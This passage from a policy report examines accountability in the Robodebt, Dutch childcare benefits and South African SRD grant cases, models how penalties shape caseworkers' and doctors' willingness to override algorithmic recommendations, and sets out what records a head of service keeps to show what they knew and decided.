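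The warnings continued after the launch. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals, decided that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The government neither appealed nor changed the scheme. The Federal Court ruled against the scheme in 2019, and Morrison, by then prime minister, apologised in June 2020. *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) has a section on the lawyers, tribunal, Ombudsman and information commissioner who might have stopped the scheme but "did not or could not". According to a summary of the royal commission's main findings by APRA (2024), an Australian financial regulator, the scheme produced inaccurate results and did not comply with the Social Security Act.

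Some people who asked questions received misleading answers. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026) found that one official, Mark Withnell, had intentionally misled the social services department in 2015 while it helped prepare the cabinet submission, and that another, Serena Wilson, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The commission cleared Morrison and three others. According to SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt*, the commission attributed Morrison's failure to realise that the advice was misleading to shortcomings in the departments.

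Holmes considered whether a minister had done the job properly, while the anti-corruption commission had to decide whether anyone's conduct was corrupt. A person can do the job badly without acting corruptly. Critics were still unhappy with the result, and The Point (2026) quotes the Greens as saying that the scheme's "architects" had "walked away scot-free".

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

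The Dutch tax authority paid parents part of the cost of childcare in advance and checked their claims later. From 2013 it used a self-learning model that gave each claim a risk score to help choose which ones to check. Until 2018 one of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. An official reviewed the highest-scoring claims, but the system did not show why a score was high.

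The model determined whom officials checked, but not the penalty. Under the authority's "all or nothing" reading of the law, parents who could not prove they had paid their full share of the childcare costs had to repay the whole year's benefit, even if the missing amount was small. Some had to repay tens of thousands of euros. Officials also suspected whole groups of fraud, and in 2014 they stopped payments to more than 200 families who used the same childminding agency.

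Giest and Klievink (2022) found in *More than a digital system* that the organisation changed gradually while its officials' work changed radically, which led to faulty decisions. In an organisation looking for fraud, an official who receives a high score without reasons can easily take it as evidence of fraud.

The finance ministry, mainly through its state secretary, a junior minister, was politically responsible for the tax authority. The warnings were in plain Dutch. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the authority, wrote that it had treated the childminding agency's customers wrongly and should compensate them. The National Ombudsman also recommended compensation that August. Neither recommendation led to compensation at the time.

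A parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It criticised ministers and officials, but also parliament, which had passed the law, and the administrative courts, which had upheld the harsh reading of it. The government resigned in January 2021. By then, tens of thousands of parents had lived with the debts for years, and some had lost their homes.

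### South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant

South Africa introduced this grant in May 2020 for people with almost no other means of support. It now pays R370 (about US\$23) a month. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), by the legal scholar Mark Gaffley, explains that the system checks applicants' bank accounts and government databases for signs of income. Regulations from April 2022 limited applications to the internet and in many cases treated the automated result as final. Anyone appealing also had to do so online.

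The bank check could count any deposit as income, including a loan or money the applicant was holding for someone else. The number of recipients fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022, although the government had estimated the target group at 18.3 million people. The regulations also changed the income test, so the automated checks may not explain the whole fall.

The social development minister was responsible for the regulations, and the South African Social Security Agency ran the checks. Recognizing the fall in recipients as a warning required no knowledge of software, because either millions of people had stopped being poor or the system was refusing people it should have paid. The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants went to court in July 2023. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that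 they cited a 33% error rate in the databases and a 99% rejection rate for appeals.

These are the applicants' figures, but they are hard to reconcile with a working appeal system. If a third of the refusals were wrong and a typical mix of people appealed, about 33 in every 100 appeals should have succeeded, rather than one. An accountable person who knew only that 99% of appeals failed could have asked what evidence the people deciding them looked at, and whether they had only checked the same databases again.

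In January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria declared several of the regulations unconstitutional, including those that authorised the bank and database checks. *SRD grant system design has ‘ulterior purpose’ to exclude people* (Roberts, 2026) reports that the judge, Leonard Twala, thought the system's design had an "ulterior purpose" of excluding people. The court ordered the government to accept applications in person, raise the income limit in line with the cost of living and gradually increase the grant.

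The government appealed. At the hearing on 25 August 2026, it defended the regulations and warned that expanding the grant could cost up to R139 billion a year (Damons, 2026, *South Africa*). The judges asked whether online applications unfairly excluded people without phones, internet access or digital skills. The Supreme Court of Appeal had still not given judgment on 25 November (Damons, 2026, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*), so the High Court's findings may not stand. About 8 million people now receive the grant. Whatever the court decides, eligible people whom the system refused have already gone without the money.

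### Questions that needed no technical knowledge

Each of these systems also raised questions for specialists, but the accountable person could have started with simpler ones.

| Case | Questions anyone could have asked | Questions for a specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Does the law allow us to calculate fortnightly income by averaging? May I see the legal advice? | How often do payslips disprove the debts, and for which kinds of worker? |
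| Dutch childcare benefits | Why does the model use nationality? Why does a small mistake cost a family the whole year's benefit? | How much does nationality raise the score once the model has used the other inputs? |
| South African grant | Is a loan from a relative income? How does someone without a phone apply? | How often are the databases wrong or out of date? |

The simple questions are the kind of inquiry the *Tameside* duty covers. They concern the law, the system's purpose and the people it affects, all of which a head of service is supposed to know about. Understanding the computation would have added little in Australia, because the whole method was a division.

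Asking whether a method is lawful is not always enough. The Dutch Council of State, the country's highest administrative court on such matters, upheld the "all or nothing" approach until October 2019, but officials also needed to ask whether the results were fair to the families concerned. In Australia, the accountable people needed to see the original legal advice, because a summary could mislead them.

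These cases probably make technical failures look rarer than they are. Lawyers can prove that a regulation is unconstitutional or that a calculation breaks the law. It is much harder to show that a neural network gives too much weight to irregular income, and the people it refuses may never suspect the problem. The simple questions should therefore come first, but they cannot replace measuring error rates by group.

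### What penalties do to reviewers

After a wrong decision, an organisation may want to punish whoever let it through. Whether punishment improves later decisions depends on which mistakes the organisation finds and which it punishes.

Let *q* be the chance, in a caseworker's opinion, that a label is wrong. Let *A* be the penalty they expect for accepting a wrong label, and *B* the penalty they expect for overriding a correct one. A caseworker who cared only about penalties would override when *q* × *A* is greater than (1 − *q*) × *B*, or

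*q* > *B* ÷ (*A* + *B*)

If the office penalizes mistaken overrides and mistaken acceptances equally, reviewers override whenever they think the label is more likely wrong than right. If it punishes only mistaken overrides, they never override unless they are certain the label is wrong.

Penalties that are equal on paper can be unequal in practice if one kind of error is caught more often. Suppose the office checks every override but discovers only one in ten of the wrong labels that caseworkers accept. The expected penalty for accepting a wrong label is then a tenth of the nominal one, and caseworkers need to be about 91% sure a label is wrong before overriding it is worth the risk. Real caseworkers also care about claimants, so they will not follow the formula exactly, but the difference in detection still pushes them toward accepting labels.

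For doctors, following the machine's recommendation appears to be the legally safer option, according to *Explainability matters* (2025). In interviews for *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025), one doctor worried that documenting whether they had accepted or rejected a recommendation could affect their liability. Doctors may also face claims for not using an accurate tool, according to *Algorithmic Authority and the Clinical Standard of Care* (2026). The paper favours hospital rules that protect clinicians who assess a flawed recommendation critically and override it.

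Punishing people for following a system's wrong recommendations has side effects too. *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (Luan, Singh and Dai, 2026) uses a mathematical model of a doctor who chooses between two treatments, only one of which is right, and can consult an AI system that is less accurate for one group of patients. The doctor pays a penalty for following a wrong recommendation for someone in that group. As the penalty rises, the doctor at first consults the system less for those patients. Once the penalty is high enough, the company that makes the system has a reason to improve its accuracy for them, and the doctor consults it more again.

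The results assume that the doctor knows exactly how accurate the system is for each group, and the analysis leaves out malpractice claims. Benefits caseworkers seldom know their system's accuracy and cannot choose whether to see its label. Still, the analysis shows that a penalty on the user can eventually put pressure on the designer, and that a moderate one may only deter people from using the system.

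*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) models penalties on companies. In the model, a firm sells AI-assisted work and promises that competent people stand behind it. Clients cannot tell whether this is true, because the work looks the same either way. People also become less able to take over when the AI is usually right. The firm can make its promise credible by agreeing to pay if the work fails. If a failure would cost the client £1,000 and the client could prove it only half the time, the firm has to promise £2,000 for the client to break even on average.

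English courts may refuse to enforce a payment far above the actual loss unless it protects a legitimate interest. Bauer supposes that keeping people able to take over could be such an interest, but that courts would recognise it only if clients were already getting real oversight for their money. Clients would get that oversight only if courts enforced the larger payments. The market can therefore settle either with or without credible promises. In Bauer's calibration for England, the tipping point between these outcomes is an expected payment of 1.77 times the loss.

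This too is a model. Bauer knows of no court that has recognised such an interest, chose its figures from legal sources instead of estimating them from data, and does not model individual reviewers. The model's most useful point for the benefits office is that a penalty clause in the provider's contract is worth less if the office cannot prove that the provider failed.

A strict penalty clause can also make the office that wins it careless. In inspection theory, a larger penalty for the inspected party leads the inspector to check less often. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) calls this the "paradox of penalties", and laboratory experiments have found the same effect. The office should therefore fix in advance the number of claims it checks each month, whatever the contract says.

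The office should base discipline of its own caseworkers on their conduct, not on whether the decision was correct. Approving refusals without opening the file is wrong even if every label was correct. A caseworker who reads the file and gives sensible reasons should not be disciplined for a mistaken decision, whether they accepted the label or overrode it. The time an override takes should not count against a caseworker's targets either. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) similarly recommends that overriding should not harm caseworkers' careers when managers measure how many cases they complete.

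### Records of what the person knew, asked and decided

An inquiry may begin years after a decision, when people remember events in ways that suit them. The head of service should keep a file that would let a stranger reconstruct what happened. Most of the material for this file already passes through their inbox.

| Record | What it would show | Example from the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Legal advice on the method, in full and in its final version | Whether the office checked that the method was lawful before using it | A lawyer's opinion on using past decisions to label new claims |
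| Test results, with the date they arrived | What the head of service knew about errors, and when | Error rates for self-employed claimants |
| Questions and answers | What they asked, and who failed to reply | "3 March: asked the provider how the model treats people who have never worked. No answer by 17 March" |
| Warnings | Whether anyone noticed a pattern | Staff reports, lost appeals and complaints, sorted by suspected fault |
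| Decisions and reasons | Why the office continued, changed or suspended the model | "Kept the model for employed claimants because checks found 2% of labels wrong" |
| Requests to superiors | Whether they had the power and staff to act | A refused request for two more caseworkers |
| Individual outputs | What happened in a disputed case | The original label, the model version and the caseworker's reasons |

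The head of service's requests to superiors matter most if the head risks becoming a "moral crumple zone", someone blamed for a failure they had little control over. The file shows whether the head asked for more staff and, if a director refused, who chose to accept the risk.

Entries should be dated and hard to alter, with a copy somewhere the head of service does not control, such as the auditor's office. They should include disagreements. If a caseworker writes that the model is misreading payslips and an engineer replies that it is not, the file should contain both messages and a note of who checked. A lawyer's warning should be finalised even when that is inconvenient.

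People will write less honestly if they expect the file to be used only against them. The organisation can help by stating in advance that recording doubts is part of the job, and by treating a missing record more seriously than an honest mistake. The head of service should also review unanswered questions every month, since a log of ignored warnings is evidence of what the head knew. A departing head should go through the open questions with their successor, who may otherwise not learn of a warning until someone asks about it in court.
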